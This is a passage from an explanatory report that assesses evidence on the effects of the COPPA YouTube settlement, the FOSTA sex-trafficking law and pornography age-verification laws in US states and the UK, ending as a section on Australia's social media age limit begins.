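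YouTube claimed to have no users under 13. Yet it told toy companies that it was the leader in reaching children aged 6 to 11, according to Inside Privacy's summary of the government's complaint. In 2018, campaign groups asked the FTC to investigate, according to Fairplay's *What Changes at YouTube Mean For Kids, Creators, and the Rest of Us*. In September 2019, Google, YouTube's owner, agreed to pay $136 million to the FTC and $34 million to New York State. The FTC said that, even with this evidence, it would have had to prove in court that YouTube knew each channel was aimed at children.

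From January 2020, YouTube required creators to label videos made for children and used software to find any they missed. It turned off personalised advertising on these videos, along with comments, notifications and playlists. The changes applied to every viewer worldwide, including adults, but only on children's videos, so researchers could use other videos as a comparison group.

*COPPAcalypse?* (Johnson, Lin and colleagues, 2024) is a difference-in-differences analysis of 5,066 popular American channels from July 2018 to December 2020. Of these, 697 had made only children's videos before the settlement, 597 had made some and 3,772 had made none. In the published version, the children's channels uploaded 18% fewer videos than the comparison predicted, and their views fell by 20%. Quality also declined, with the proportion of original content falling by 9%, captions written by hand by 28%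 and viewers' ratings by 9%.

Creators had a financial reason to cut back. Johnson and colleagues had no general data on advertising prices, but one creator showed them a 73% fall. Channels that made videos for both children and older viewers shifted towards older viewers. In the working paper, 17.5% of the children's channels uploaded nothing in 2020, compared with 5.1% of the comparison group.

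The estimate for uploads is credible. Uploads by the two groups had followed similar trends before the settlement. Advertisers might have moved their money to the comparison channels, which would exaggerate the effect, so Johnson and colleagues also compared the children's channels with the same type of channel a year earlier and got almost the same result. The estimate for views is less certain because the data begin only in October 2019, the pandemic started soon after the change, and the effect weakened from autumn 2020 for reasons the researchers could not explain.

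The 20% is also an average across channels, so it doesn't measure the change in total time children spent watching. In the working paper, views fell by 36% for the smallest quarter of children's channels and did not change significantly for the largest. Suppose three channels have 100 views each and a fourth has 9,700. If the small ones lose 30% and the large one loses nothing, the average loss per channel is 22.5%, but total views fall by only 0.9%. Children may therefore have watched nearly as much as before, but from fewer creators.

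Whether this was a side harm depends on what children lost. Educational channels cut their uploads about as much as other channels did, which plausibly hurt children, but having fewer videos of children opening toys may not have. The study does not measure what children did instead or how much privacy they gained.

It also does not isolate the effect of COPPA's minimum requirements. The rule allowed some personalisation that YouTube turned off, and Collins notes in *FTC Reaches Landmark Settlement Regarding Kids' Privacy* that parts of the settlement went beyond the law. The Center for Digital Democracy, one of the groups behind the complaint, blames Google for choosing a solution that burdened creators.

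The settlement changed YouTube's conduct far more than the small early fines had changed the conduct of general sites. But its protection still depends on videos being labeled correctly. According to Mondaq, Disney later agreed to pay $10 million over claims that it had failed to label children's videos on YouTube. The labels also don't protect a child who watches general-audience videos on an account with an adult's birthdate.

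### The 2025 amendments

In January 2025 the FTC finished its first major revision of the rule since 2013. Companies now need separate consent to share a child's data with third parties, unless the sharing is integral to the service, and they may not keep the data indefinitely. The definition of personal information now includes biometric data such as fingerprints and faceprints. The FTC dropped a proposal to limit notifications that encourage children to keep using a service. It could not change the "actual knowledge" standard, which is part of the Act, so general-audience sites have the same reason as before to nominally ban under-13s.

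Companies had until April 2026 to comply with most of the changes, which is too recent for a good evaluation of their effects.

### Whether children's privacy improved

COPPA probably reduced data collection on children's sites, and the YouTube settlement reduced it on children's videos. These results don't show that companies now collect less data about children overall, because children also use general sites. For example, if a child spends ten hours a week on children's sites that collect one unit of data an hour, and five hours on general sites that collect three units an hour, the total is 10 + 15 = 25 units. If a law then halves collection on the children's sites but makes them duller, and the child moves three hours to general sites under a false age, the total rises to 7 × 0.5 + 8 × 3 = 27.5 units, even though collection fell on every site the law reached.

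To find out whether the total amount of data collected from children rose or fell, researchers would need to know the true ages of a sample of children and record what all their apps and websites collect, before and after a change in the law. Children aged 13 and 14, whom COPPA does not cover, could serve as a comparison group if the change did not also affect the services they use. Nobody has such data. The FTC's surveys counted sites, boyd and colleagues counted accounts, and Johnson and colleagues counted videos and views.

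Researchers can record what data children's apps send out. In 2018 the computer scientist Irwin Reyes and colleagues ran 5,855 popular free Android apps for children and monitored the data they sent. Most of the apps potentially violated COPPA, mainly because of software from other companies that developers had built into them. The study measured the apps only once, with no earlier measurement for comparison. It is too late to get one for the original law, because nobody recorded what individual children gave away online before 2000. The 2025 amendments can still be evaluated with a before-and-after comparison if someone recorded children's apps before companies changed them.

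## The US law against online sex trafficking (FOSTA)

The Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA), which President Donald Trump signed on 11 April 2018, made websites legally responsible for some of what their users post. Many people call it FOSTA-SESTA because it absorbed a Senate bill, the Stop Enabling Sex Traffickers Act. US law defines sex trafficking as causing adults to sell sex through force, fraud or coercion, or causing anyone under 18 to sell sex by any means.

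Five days before the president signed FOSTA, federal authorities seized Backpage, the largest site for sex advertisements and the one Congress had most in mind. Much of the dispute over the law's effects concerns how to separate them from the effects of the seizure.

### What the law changed

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects websites from liability for most of what their users post. It never covered federal crimes, but it blocked most lawsuits and state prosecutions over such posts. Congress gave trafficking victims a right to sue in 2003, but courts dismissed their suits against sites that had carried their traffickers' ads.

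FOSTA made four changes, as Judge Patricia Millett described them in the D.C. Circuit's *Woodhull Freedom Foundation v. United States* (2023). First, it created a federal crime of running a website "with the intent to promote or facilitate the prostitution of another person", punishable by up to 10 years in prison, or 25 if the operator promotes the prostitution of five or more people or recklessly disregards that the site contributes to trafficking. Second, it removed Section 230's protection against victims' lawsuits and state prosecutions over conduct that breaks the federal trafficking law, including conduct before 2018. Third, it let state attorneys general sue. Fourth, it defined what counts as taking part in a trafficking venture.

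Supporters of the law had focused mainly on trafficking, but the crime it created covers prostitution in general, including by consenting adults. This gave cautious companies reason to remove anything that might help someone sell sex.

### What Congress heard

The evidence against Backpage was strong. Zeng, Smith and Danaher report in *Internet Governance Through Site Shutdowns* that tips about suspected child sex trafficking to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children rose by 846% between 2010 and 2015. Almost three quarters of the tips from the public concerned Backpage ads. Part of the rise may reflect more reporting, and tips don't measure how many children traffickers sold. Senate investigators also concluded that Backpage had published ads after deleting words such as "lolita" and "amber alert" from them, which suggests that it knew what some of the ads were for.

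Victims argued that Section 230 denied them a remedy. Three young women whom traffickers had sold through Backpage at age 15 sued the site and lost in a federal appeals court in 2016. Yvonne Ambrose told a Senate committee that her 16-year-old daughter, Desiree Robinson, was killed after traffickers advertised her on the site. State prosecutors also objected to Section 230, because a California judge had dismissed pimping charges against Backpage's owners under it.

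Senator Ron Wyden, who had co-written Section 230, warned that the bill would make dangerous criminals harder to catch and would favour large technology companies over startups. The Justice Department supported the bill's aim but warned that part of it would make traffickers harder to prosecute, according to Techdirt's *New Study Says The Removal Of Craigslist Erotic Services Pages* (2019). The department was concerned that the new definition of a trafficking venture gave prosecutors more to prove at trial. Advocates for sex workers and some anti-trafficking groups said that the bill would endanger people who sold sex, according to *The Protection Paradox* (2024). A guest post on Eric Goldman's blog, *Would Shutting Down Backpage Reduce Violence Against Women?* (November 2017), made the same argument using new research on Craigslist, a classified ads site. The House passed the bill by 388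 votes to 25 and the Senate by 97 to 2.

Nobody had shown that closing a site reduces trafficking, and the closest precedent was discouraging. When Craigslist removed its adult section in 2010 under pressure from 17 state attorneys general, buyers and sellers moved to Backpage, which became the market leader.

### How websites reacted

Two days after the Senate vote, Craigslist closed its personal ads, including those that had nothing to do with sex, citing FOSTA. It also removed its therapeutic services section, where Eric Koszyk, a licensed massage therapist, had found clients. Reddit, Google and Microsoft also closed or restricted services, according to Roll Call's *Advocates for sex workers vindicated in Section 230 debate*. One advocacy group abandoned a tool that would have let sex workers report violent clients.

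These changes came before anyone was charged under the law, so the number of prosecutions is a poor measure of its effect. A company that earns little from personal ads will stop running them rather than risk a 25-year sentence for its managers.

The Backpage seizure, by contrast, relied on laws older than FOSTA, against money laundering and using interstate business to promote prostitution. Section 230 had never blocked prosecutors from using these laws, so Backpage would probably have closed that April even if Congress had rejected the bill.

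### Prosecutions and lawsuits

Congress had ordered the Government Accountability Office (GAO), its audit agency, to report on the money that victims recovered under the law. GAO's *Sex Trafficking* (2021) found that by March 2021 prosecutors had brought one case under the aggravated part of the new crime and had not sought restitution in it. Victims had won no damages, and a court had dismissed the only suit brought under the provision. Prosecutors had also charged a man in Oklahoma with the basic version of the crime in 2019, but the judge acquitted him of that charge.

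Justice Department officials explained to GAO that the law was new and applied only to conduct after its signing, and that prosecutors were already succeeding with racketeering and money laundering charges. Between 2014 and 2020, prosecutors brought at least 11 cases against people who ran sites for commercial sex, including three over Backpage.

GAO also found that many operators had moved their sites abroad, mainly to Europe, and that no single site had replaced Backpage. It said that it could not trace the changes in the market to the law or the seizure alone. The FBI's ability to find victims and traffickers had fallen significantly, which the FBI attributed to the loss of Backpage. Backpage had generally answered legal requests for information, whereas requests to foreign companies could take months or years.

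In the one aggravated case, Wilhan Martono pleaded guilty in 2021. He had registered several replacement sites within two days of the seizure and taken in more than $21 million. A judge sentenced him to 97 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit more than $15 million, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *CityXGuide Owner Sentenced to 8+ Years in Prison* (2022).

The Backpage prosecution lasted until 2025. Co-founder Michael Lacey was sentenced to five years in prison for one count of money laundering, and two other executives were sentenced to ten years each, First Amendment Watch reported. The judge had thrown out dozens of other counts for lack of evidence, according to Brown (2024). All three men appealed, and free-speech groups supported them in FIRE's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025). Former chief executive Carl Ferrer, who testified for the government, received three years'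 probation, according to his lawyers, HWG LLP, in *HWG Secures Landmark Sentencing Result in High Profile Backpage.com Prosecution* (2025).

Victims who sue must meet a demanding standard. In *Does v. Reddit* (2022), the Ninth Circuit ruled that they can use FOSTA's exception only if the website's own conduct broke the criminal trafficking law, which requires actual knowledge. *DC Circuit Upholds FOSTA's Constitutionality by Narrowing It* (Goldman, 2023) lists further Ninth Circuit rulings in favour of websites. Other courts have been more open to these suits. In 2023 the Seventh Circuit let a victim sue Salesforce, which had sold business software to Backpage. The cases also move slowly. The plaintiff in the Ninth Circuit's *Doe v. WebGroup Czech Republic* (2026) sued a group of pornography companies in 2021, and her lawyers were still arguing an appeal in July 2026.

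Free-speech groups failed to overturn the law, but they got the D.C. Circuit to narrow it in 2023, five years after Craigslist removed its personal ads. The judges gave "facilitate" its criminal-law meaning, which is roughly helping someone commit a crime. The Woodhull Freedom Foundation's *DC Circuit Upholds FOSTA* (2023) quotes the court as saying that the crime does not cover speech that "discusses, educates, or informs about prostitution".

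### What happened after the two sites closed

Zeng, Smith and Danaher made the most careful attempt to measure the effects on trafficking and violence. Both sites closed everywhere at almost the same time, so the researchers could not compare affected cities with unaffected ones. Instead, they compared 153 cities that had different numbers of sex ads per resident on the two sites before the closures. If the closures affected trafficking or violence, the changes should have been larger in cities that had more ads.

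By October 2018, most of the ads had moved to other sites, which gained 0.73 ads for every ad a city lost. The table gives the estimated effects on other outcomes in the nine months after the closures, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the study's standard errors.

| Outcome | Estimated change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reported sex trafficking cases | −2.5% | −33% to +28% |
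| Prostitution arrests | +5.7% | −1% to +13% |
| Killings of women | −1.6% | −23% to +20% |
| Reported rapes | +2.0% | −4% to +8% |

None of these changes is statistically significant, but the confidence intervals for trafficking and killings are wide. The data are consistent with reported trafficking falling or rising by a quarter. Trafficking reports were also rare, and only about half the cities had two or more in two years.

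Zeng, Smith and Danaher's method couldn't detect an effect that was the same in every city, so they would have found nothing if fear of the new law had cut trafficking by 10% in each one. They say they evaluated the closures, not FOSTA as a whole. They also combined the two sites' ads, although only Craigslist closed its section because of the law. Separate estimates for the two sites would come closer to isolating FOSTA's effect.

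*Can Platform Accountability Reduce Sex Trafficking?*, an unfinished conference draft by Zeng, Chen and colleagues, offers some evidence in the law's favour. It uses prices from a site where customers review people who sell sex. After the law passed, prices for the youngest group rose by 7 to 17% relative to those of older sellers. The researchers infer that fewer minors were for sale, since a smaller supply should raise prices. But the site lists nobody as under 18, so they had to guess which sellers might be minors. The site also gained users when a larger rival blocked American visitors after the law passed, and wealthier customers or a different mix of sellers could also have raised prices.

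### Craigslist and the killing of women

The claim that online ads protect women comes mainly from research on Craigslist's earlier "erotic services" section, which the company opened in different cities at different times from 2002. Cunningham, DeAngelo and Tripp (2017), in *Craigslist's Effect on Violence Against Women*, estimated that the section reduced killings of women by 17.4%. They suggested that it made sellers safer by letting them work indoors and screen clients. The published version, *Did Craigslist's Erotic Services Reduce Female Homicide and Rape?* (2024), estimates that the section reduced killings of women by 12 to 18% and reported rapes by 7 to 9%.

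Feifer, Raphael and Yagci Sokat (2019), in *Do Prostitution Advertisements Reduce Violence Against Women?*, dispute these findings, though they did not reanalyze the data. They note that the homicide estimate fell to 10% in a 2019 draft, which also dropped the result on rape. Their best objection is that the study counts killings of all women, few of whom sold sex. Devon Brewer and colleagues estimated in 2006 that prostitutes made up about 2.7% of women killed in the United States, so even if Craigslist had prevented all of those deaths, killings of women would have fallen by only about 2.7%. If the true share were three times as high, the fall would still be at most about 8%.

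Cunningham and colleagues answer part of this criticism. The 2019 draft found that the section had no effect on killings of men or on killings of women by their partners, which makes a general decline in violence a less likely explanation. Some protective effect is plausible, but 12 to 18% is hard to believe.

The result also doesn't show what happened in 2018. Craigslist's section opened when there were few alternatives, whereas in 2018 most ads soon reappeared elsewhere. If the closures had fully reversed a fall of 12 to 18%, killings would have risen by 14 to 22%. The estimates by Zeng, Smith and Danaher point to no such rise, but their interval reaches +20%, so a rise within most of that range remains possible.

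### Sex workers' accounts

Surveys of sex workers cover losses that crime statistics miss. *Erased* (Blunt and Wolf, 2020) reports an online survey of 98 people and a partner group's survey of 38 street-based workers. Sex workers helped design and run the research. About 72% of the online group said their finances had become less stable, and about a third reported more violence from clients. Most of the street-based workers reported no direct effect from the law, according to the Daily Dot. One would expect this difference if losing the websites caused the harm.

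Reason's *Deplatforming Doesn't Make Sex Work Safer* describes a larger survey of 440 sex workers across the country, published in 2024 by Melissa Ditmore and colleagues. They too concluded that losing online platforms made working conditions worse.

Nobody has a list of sex workers to sample at random, so researchers recruit through networks and advocacy groups. People hurt by the closures are probably more likely to take part. If 30% of sex workers lost income and were three times as likely as the rest to answer a survey, about 56% of respondents would be people who lost income. Such surveys also miss most trafficking victims and people who stopped selling sex. They are good evidence that some workers lost income and ways to screen clients, but they can't show how many did.

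### Whether the law backfired

No study has shown that FOSTA increased sex trafficking. The best argument that it might have is that investigators lost a source of evidence, which would also distort the statistics. Suppose there are 500 victims and police learn of 10% of them, or 50. If losing Backpage cuts that share to 8% and police still learn of 50, the number of victims has risen to 625. So a steady count of known victims could hide an increase. But nobody knows how far detection fell, and much of the loss came from the seizure of Backpage, which older laws allowed.

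The evidence of side harms is stronger. When Craigslist removed lawful ads, it blamed the law, and sex workers' accounts of lost income are believable even though the samples are selective. No one knows whether more women died.

A separate criticism is that prosecutors hardly used the new crime. This suggests that they didn't need it, since they had closed Backpage without it. Victims did need the exception for lawsuits, because Section 230 had made it hard for them to sue, but the courts' strict reading of the exception has limited its benefit. So far FOSTA has had clear costs and no demonstrated reduction in trafficking, which is a poor result but doesn't show that the law backfired. In December 2019, senators proposed a federal study of its effects on sex workers. Five years later, Warren (2024) was still asking the health and justice departments for one.

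## Age checks for pornography in US states and the United Kingdom

FOSTA made websites liable for some of their users' posts without making clear which posts were safe to keep. Age-verification laws give pornography sites a more precise duty, which is to check that every visitor is an adult. Louisiana's law, the first in a US state, took effect on 1 January 2023. The United Kingdom has required similar checks on all pornography sites since July 2025.

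### What the laws require

*Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) counts 25 states with laws that require pornography sites to check visitors' ages, most of which closely follow Louisiana's wording. By November 2026 there were 27, according to State of Surveillance's *Age Verification and Pornography Laws by State (2026)*. A site must check each visitor's age with an official identity document or a comparable method, such as credit card details, and can hire another company to do it. Asking visitors to tick a box does not count, and sites that ignore the law risk fines. The laws cover only sites that specialise in pornography, so a social network where some users post it doesn't have to check anyone's age.

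American courts had long blocked similar federal laws. The Supreme Court struck down a ban on indecent material online in 1997, and in 2004 it kept a narrower law suspended, partly because parents could use filters instead. But in June 2025 it upheld the Texas law by six votes to three in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, a challenge brought by the adult industry's trade association. Justice Clarence Thomas reasoned that states may keep children from material that is obscene for them, that this power includes requiring proof of age, and that the burden on adults is incidental. He therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, under which a law must serve an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. Justice Elena Kagan, in dissent, wanted strict scrutiny, the test that California's law on violent games had failed.

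The legal test affected how much evidence a state needed. California lost partly because its studies were ambiguous. Texas did not have to show that age checks would work better than filters, or that children would be better off. Techdirt, which opposes these laws, argues that the ruling effectively overturned the earlier cases and that age checks are now spreading to other kinds of sites.

The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 is broader, because it also covers social networks that allow pornography. It requires "highly effective" methods of finding out a user's age, known as age assurance. Ofcom, the communications regulator, lists seven methods that can meet this standard, including face scans, identity documents and bank records, and rejects self-declared ages. Sites that publish their own pornography had to comply from January 2025, and sites where users upload it from 25 July 2025. Ofcom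 enforces the Act and can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue.

### The evidence beforehand

Legislators had good evidence that many children saw pornography. In a 2023 survey that Brown and colleagues cite, more than half of American children said they had seen it before they were 13, and 40% of boys and 24% of girls aged 13 to 17 had deliberately viewed it in the past week. The Independent's *Age verification enforced on UK porn sites next month* reported that Ofcom had tracked the devices of British children aged 8 to 14 and found that 8% visited a pornography site in a month. The Children's Commissioner for England surveyed the problem in the last weeks before the UK rule began, and in *Sex is kind of broken now* she called the results a picture of "what rock bottom looks like".

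The evidence that pornography damages children was weaker. Meta-analyses had found that people who watch more of it are more likely to be sexually aggressive, but aggressive people may also seek it out. Two economic studies linked pornography to more rape and other sex crimes, though an earlier one had disputed such a link. Most of this research concerned adults or whole populations. Many supporters of age checks, however, think seeing pornography is itself harmful to a child, so for them a fall in exposure is enough. In a 2023 poll, 83% of registered voters backed a national age check for adult sites.

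It was easy to foresee how visitors and companies might avoid the laws. Sites identify a visitor's state from their internet address, which a VPN replaces with one from elsewhere. Visitors could also switch sites, as people selling sex had done when Craigslist closed its adult section. When Pornhub, the largest pornography site, removed all videos from unverified users in 2020, much of its audience went to competitors. The biggest companies were also outside the United States, and nobody knew whether a state could make them comply. Pornhub's owner is Canadian, and a Czech company owns its two main rivals, XVideos and XNXX.

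Pornhub blocked all users, including adults, in every state with an age-check law except Louisiana, where it checks ages, and Ohio, where it argues that the law does not apply to it. XVideos and XNXX ignored the laws.

### Searches in US states

Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2026), in *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, used Google Trends, which shows how popular a search term is in each state over time. They compared states that had passed age-check laws with a synthetic control built from states that had not. Three months after the laws passed, searches for the main site that complied were 51% lower than the synthetic control predicted. Searches for the main site that did not comply were 48.1% higher, and searches for VPN services were 23.6% higher. The study was preregistered, and many other reasonable models gave similar results.

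These figures don't show that nearly all the lost viewing moved to the other site, because the percentages apply to different totals. If 100 people a day searched for the first site and 70 for the second, a 51% fall would remove 51 searches and a 48.1% rise would add about 34, leaving about 17 unexplained. Google Trends reports relative popularity rather than search counts, so researchers cannot do this calculation with the real numbers.

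Searches are also an imperfect measure of viewing. Lang and colleagues found that searches for these sites and visits to them moved closely together from 2020 to 2025, but a block can weaken that link. Someone who searches for Pornhub in Texas finds a notice instead of videos, while a regular visitor to XVideos may type in the address without searching. Google Trends locates people by IP address, so it counts a Texan whose VPN is set to New York as a New Yorker.

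Most importantly, the search data do not include users' ages. If under-18s made 5% of the searches and all of them stopped, searches would fall by 5%. A 51% fall must therefore come mostly from adults, whom the laws were not trying to stop. The data are consistent with either a large change among children or none.

### Viewing time in US states

Brown and colleagues used a better source, the audience measurement company Comscore, which recruits people who agree to install software that logs every site they visit and for how long. The panel had about 550,000 members, all adults, and the data covered 2022 to 2024. The software records visits even when a VPN is on, and members' home locations come from their registration details. The researchers compared people in each state where Pornhub was blocked with people in states where it was still available, from 16 weeks before the block to eight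 weeks after it.

The table shows what happened to every 100 hours that people had spent on the 25 most popular adult sites.

| Where the time went | Hours |
|---|---|
| Stayed on sites that never restricted access | about 50 |
| Continued on restricted sites, mostly through VPNs | about 30 |
| Moved from restricted sites to unrestricted ones | about 10 |
| Stopped | about 10 |

Restricted sites therefore lost about 20 of their 50 hours. About half of the lost time moved to sites without restrictions, and the other half was no longer spent on adult sites. These data measure displacement much better than searches do, because they count minutes, include people who use VPNs and cover more than 200,000 smaller sites. Brown and colleagues found no shift to those smaller sites. Almost all the displaced time went to XVideos and XNXX, whose combined viewing rose by a little over a quarter, much less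 than the 48.1% rise in searches.

The VPN figure is an inference, because the software does not record whether a VPN is on. Brown and colleagues assumed that nearly all the time people still spent on restricted sites came through a VPN, but some of it must have come from people who only looked at Pornhub's notice or who proved their age on a site that allowed it. The panel's data exclude private browsing, and 87% of its devices were desktop computers, although about 92% of Pornhub's American visits come from phones. The results are therefore more reliable as proportions than as totals. The data end in 2024, before the Supreme Court's decision. Florida has since sued XVideos and XNXX, and if such suits succeed, fewer than half of the hours will be beyond the laws' reach.

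Brown and colleagues found two conflicting clues about minors. Viewing fell less among 18- to 24-year-olds than among 25- to 44-year-olds, apparently because younger adults used VPNs more, which suggests that teenagers would get round the block too. But on desktop computers, viewing fell more in households with children than in others, which could mean that some children who used the family computer gave up. Total viewing fell by no more than 15% in any group they studied.

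### Visits to pornography sites in the UK

The British rule applies nationwide, and the largest sites have obeyed it. XVideos and XNXX, which ignored the American state laws, check ages in the UK. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) found that all ten of the most popular pornography sites had checks by June 2026, as did 64 of the top 100, up from 41 in August 2025. Of the other 36, ten blocked British visitors and 26 let them in without checks.

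Ofcom estimates that daily visits to about 21,000 adult sites fell by roughly a third between the start of the rule and January 2026. That is much more than the 8 to 10% fall in the American study, and wider compliance probably explains part of the gap. But the two figures measure different things, since Ofcom's has no comparison group and leaves out people who turned on a VPN before browsing. According to Ofcom figures in BMG Research's *Children's circumvention behaviours online* (2026), daily users of VPN apps doubled to about 1.5 million after the rule began and still numbered about 900,000 in November. That suggests about 150,000 more than before the rule, though nobody knows how many of them were children.

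Ofcom also followed 58 pornography sites whose policies had not changed since the rule began. Visits fell sharply at sites with checks and stayed roughly level at the 17 without. However, 10 of those 17 grew, including one that went from nearly 10,000 daily visitors to about 25,000. The number of top 100 sites with checks has been falling since January 2026 because unchecked sites have climbed the rankings.

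Complying with age-check laws hurts sites that rely on advertising, because they lose income with every visitor who leaves rather than complete a check. At most a quarter of low-traffic sites have introduced checks. Ofcom has investigated the providers of 88 services, and 73% of those services have since added checks or blocked UK users. It has fined seven providers a total of about £4.4 million. But the top 100 sites receive only a little over 20% of British visits to adult sites. Most visits go to thousands of small sites, which Ofcom would have to pursue one at a time.

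### What changed for British children

The figures so far cover adults or everyone, but Ofcom has also surveyed children about age checks. Among 8- to 17-year-olds with a social media profile, the share who had ever been asked to prove their age rose from 41% in July 2025 to 51% in January 2026. Of those who had been asked, the share who met a check stronger than stating their age rose from 25% to 43%. So about 22% of the children with profiles had met such a check, up from about 10%. These figures may be too low, because some social networks guess users' ages in the background, which children would not notice.

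The most direct evidence about pornography comes from Ofcom's *Children's Passive Online Measurement* (2026). With their parents' consent, 701 children aged 8 to 14 had tracking software on their devices for 28 days, between October 2025 and March 2026. Of these children, 8% visited a pornography site. About half of that 8% visited only sites with age checks. The rest, 4% of all the children, reached at least one site without checks and so probably saw pornography. Nearly two thirds of visits lasted less than ten seconds, which suggests that children were moving from site to site looking for one that would let them in.

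Ofcom's earlier study also found 8%, but the matching figures don't mean that nothing changed. Before the rule, a visit usually led to pornography, whereas now it often leads only to an age check. The studies also don't show that exposure halved from 8% to 4%, because Ofcom changed how it recruited children and screened the data between them, and it warns against comparing the results.

Only five children who visited pornography sites took part in both studies. Their visits to Pornhub fell from 122 to eight, but four of the five visited more sites than before. One 14-year-old boy used only Pornhub in the first study, for 26 minutes. In the second, he spent an hour across 25 sites, nearly half of it on a single site without age checks. Five children are too few to generalise from, but their browsing shows both deterrence and displacement.

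The tracking also has gaps. On iPhones and iPads, switching on a VPN turns the tracking software off. Parents had to agree to the monitoring, and the children knew about it. Nobody over 14 took part, although older teenagers watch more pornography.

In May 2026, BMG Research surveyed 2,299 people aged 11 to 17 for the government. About 26% had ever used a VPN, and 7% said they used one to reach age-restricted sites, apps or games. In a separate Ofcom survey, 5% had used one for that purpose in the past six months. More than half of the children who had used a VPN had started within the past year, but VPN use rises with age, so some of them would have started even without age checks.

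Switching sites was much more common. In BMG Research's survey, 37% had deliberately chosen a site, app or game because it had no age check. The survey also found that 39% had got round an age check at least once, but this includes checks that ask users to tick a box or enter a birthdate, so it is weaker evidence against the law than it seems. Giving a false birthdate was the most common method. A quarter of children had got past a check by posing as someone older. Of these, only 11% had used a parent's or relative's identity document and 6% had used an altered image or a disguise. These figures are probably too low, since some children will not admit to breaking rules.

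Ofcom's *Children's Online Experiences* (2026) compares surveys from spring 2025 and from November and December 2025 that asked 11- to 17-year-olds what they recalled seeing in the previous four weeks.

| Share who recalled seeing | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the listed kinds of harmful content | 70% | 73% |
| The most harmful kinds (pornography, suicide, self-harm, eating disorders) | 30% | 31% |
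| Something inappropriate that upset or scared them or made them uncomfortable | 29% | 24% |

With about 1,400 children in the earlier survey and 1,600 in the later one, a change of up to 3 points could easily be chance, so only the last row shows a clear change. That row relies on children's memories of how they felt, and Ofcom advises caution. The first row is a poor guide to pornography, because the most common items on the list were bullying and hateful content. In the later survey, 11% recalled pornography. Social networks must also protect children from bullying and hateful content, but the Act does not require age checks for these.

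Internet Matters, a British online safety organisation, reported in its own survey that 25% of children had come across one of the most harmful kinds of content in the past year. None of these surveys has a comparison group of children outside the UK.

Checks on pornography sites also can't stop children from seeing pornography elsewhere. Among the children in BMG Research's survey who had recently seen explicit sexual content, 40% had come across it while scrolling and 25% had been searching for it.

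### How well the checks work

The most common check is a face scan, in which software estimates the user's age from a picture. Face scans made up 68% of completed checks on the pornography sites that Ofcom examined. They are least reliable near the age limit. For example, if estimates are right on average and their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of two and a half years, about a third of people who have just turned 17 would pass a check with a pass mark of 18.

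Ofcom therefore recommends a "challenge age", as in shops that ask anyone who looks under 25 for identification. With a pass mark of 25, fewer than one in a thousand of the same 17-year-olds would get through. But about 98% of people who have just turned 20 would also fail and would have to provide more data to prove their age, often an identity document.

Nearly all the pornography sites that Ofcom examined used a challenge age with their face scans, but four of the five social networks that scanned faces before showing adult content did not. Four other networks relied on software that infers age from a user's behaviour, which can work only after a child has used the service for some time. In December 2025, around one in ten 15- to 17-year-olds spent time on dating services whose age checks were supposed to keep them out.

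Where a site puts the check also matters. Pornhub showed nothing until a visitor had passed the check, and the children in the tracking study spent 51 minutes there in total. They spent almost seven hours on XVideos, where visitors could browse images before reaching the check. Most of the children may never have passed it, but a site that shows images before the check has to be sure that none are pornographic.

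### Privacy and device-level checks

Age checks at individual sites require adults to hand over evidence of their identity to watch lawful material. Identity records held by websites had already leaked in South Korea. In October 2025 Discord, a chat service, disclosed that a breach involving a customer service contractor might have exposed photographs of about 70,000 users' identity documents, which the contractor had been using to review appeals over age decisions.

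Companies can limit this risk. Some of the services that Ofcom examined receive only a pass or fail result from the company that does the check, and two social networks process face scans entirely on the user's phone. But among people who had given up online pornography because they did not want to prove their age, 94% cited at least one concern about personal data.

The 10 hours in every 100 that stopped in the American study were all adults' viewing. Anyone who thinks adults should be free to watch pornography would count that part of the fall in traffic as a side harm, while people who believe pornography also harms adults would count it as a benefit.

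An alternative is for phones to verify their owner's age once, during setup, and then send websites a signal that the user is an adult or a child. Sites would no longer need their own checks, and a VPN would not get around the system because the signal comes from the phone. If this had kept every VPN user in the American study off restricted sites, the 30 hours they spent there would have been lost too. If half of those hours had moved elsewhere, as half of the other lost hours did, total viewing would have fallen by 25% instead of 10%. The fall would probably have been smaller than 25%, since people who go to the trouble of using a VPN are likely to be keener than average.

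Brown and colleagues point out that device checks would not affect the 50 hours spent on sites that ignore the law, because those sites could ignore the age signal too. The checks also fail when a child uses a parent's phone, much as Chinese children borrowed adults' gaming accounts. And they move the identity problem to Apple and Google, which would hold or vouch for the ages of nearly everyone with a smartphone.

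Governments are moving towards age checks by phone companies and app stores. Apple introduced age checks for British iPhone and iPad users in March 2026. In July the US Supreme Court declined to block a Texas law that requires app stores to verify ages and get parents' consent before minors download apps, according to the Associated Press article *Supreme Court won't block Texas from enforcing a law requiring age verification* (2026). Checks on downloads don't affect pornography watched in a browser unless the phone also passes the user's age to websites. The regulator Ofcom says in its *Use of Age Assurance Report 2026* (2026) that no single method removes the risk of circumvention, and calls for protections at several levels. The question of where to check ages has become more pressing because the British government plans to keep under-16s off some social networks from 2027.

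### Children's wellbeing

No study yet shows whether children's wellbeing changed after these laws. Researchers have measured searches, viewing time, visits and what children remember seeing. Brown and colleagues say they cannot judge whether less viewing made anyone better off.

Researchers could estimate how the American laws affected teenagers' health and behaviour by comparing states with difference-in-differences, because the laws took effect at different times. The UK rule took effect everywhere at once, so researchers would have to compare the UK with other countries. Comparing people just under and just over 18 would be hard to interpret, because people also leave school, start jobs and become able to buy alcohol at around that age.

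The effect would probably be hard to detect even if it exists. Suppose 40% of teenage boys watch pornography every week, and this raises their risk of some problem from 10% to 15%. Then 12% of all boys have the problem. If a law cut weekly viewing by a tenth, to 36%, that share would fall to 11.8%. A survey would need about 400,000 boys in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 0.2 percentage points.

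## Australia's minimum age for social media accounts

Since 10 December 2025, large social media platforms have had to take reasonable steps to stop Australians under 16 from creating or keeping accounts. Unlike age checks for pornography, which restrict material that few people think children should see, this age limit covers services that most Australian teenagers use every day. No country had tried such a limit before, and other governments began to copy it before the first results came in.

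### Accounts, not viewing

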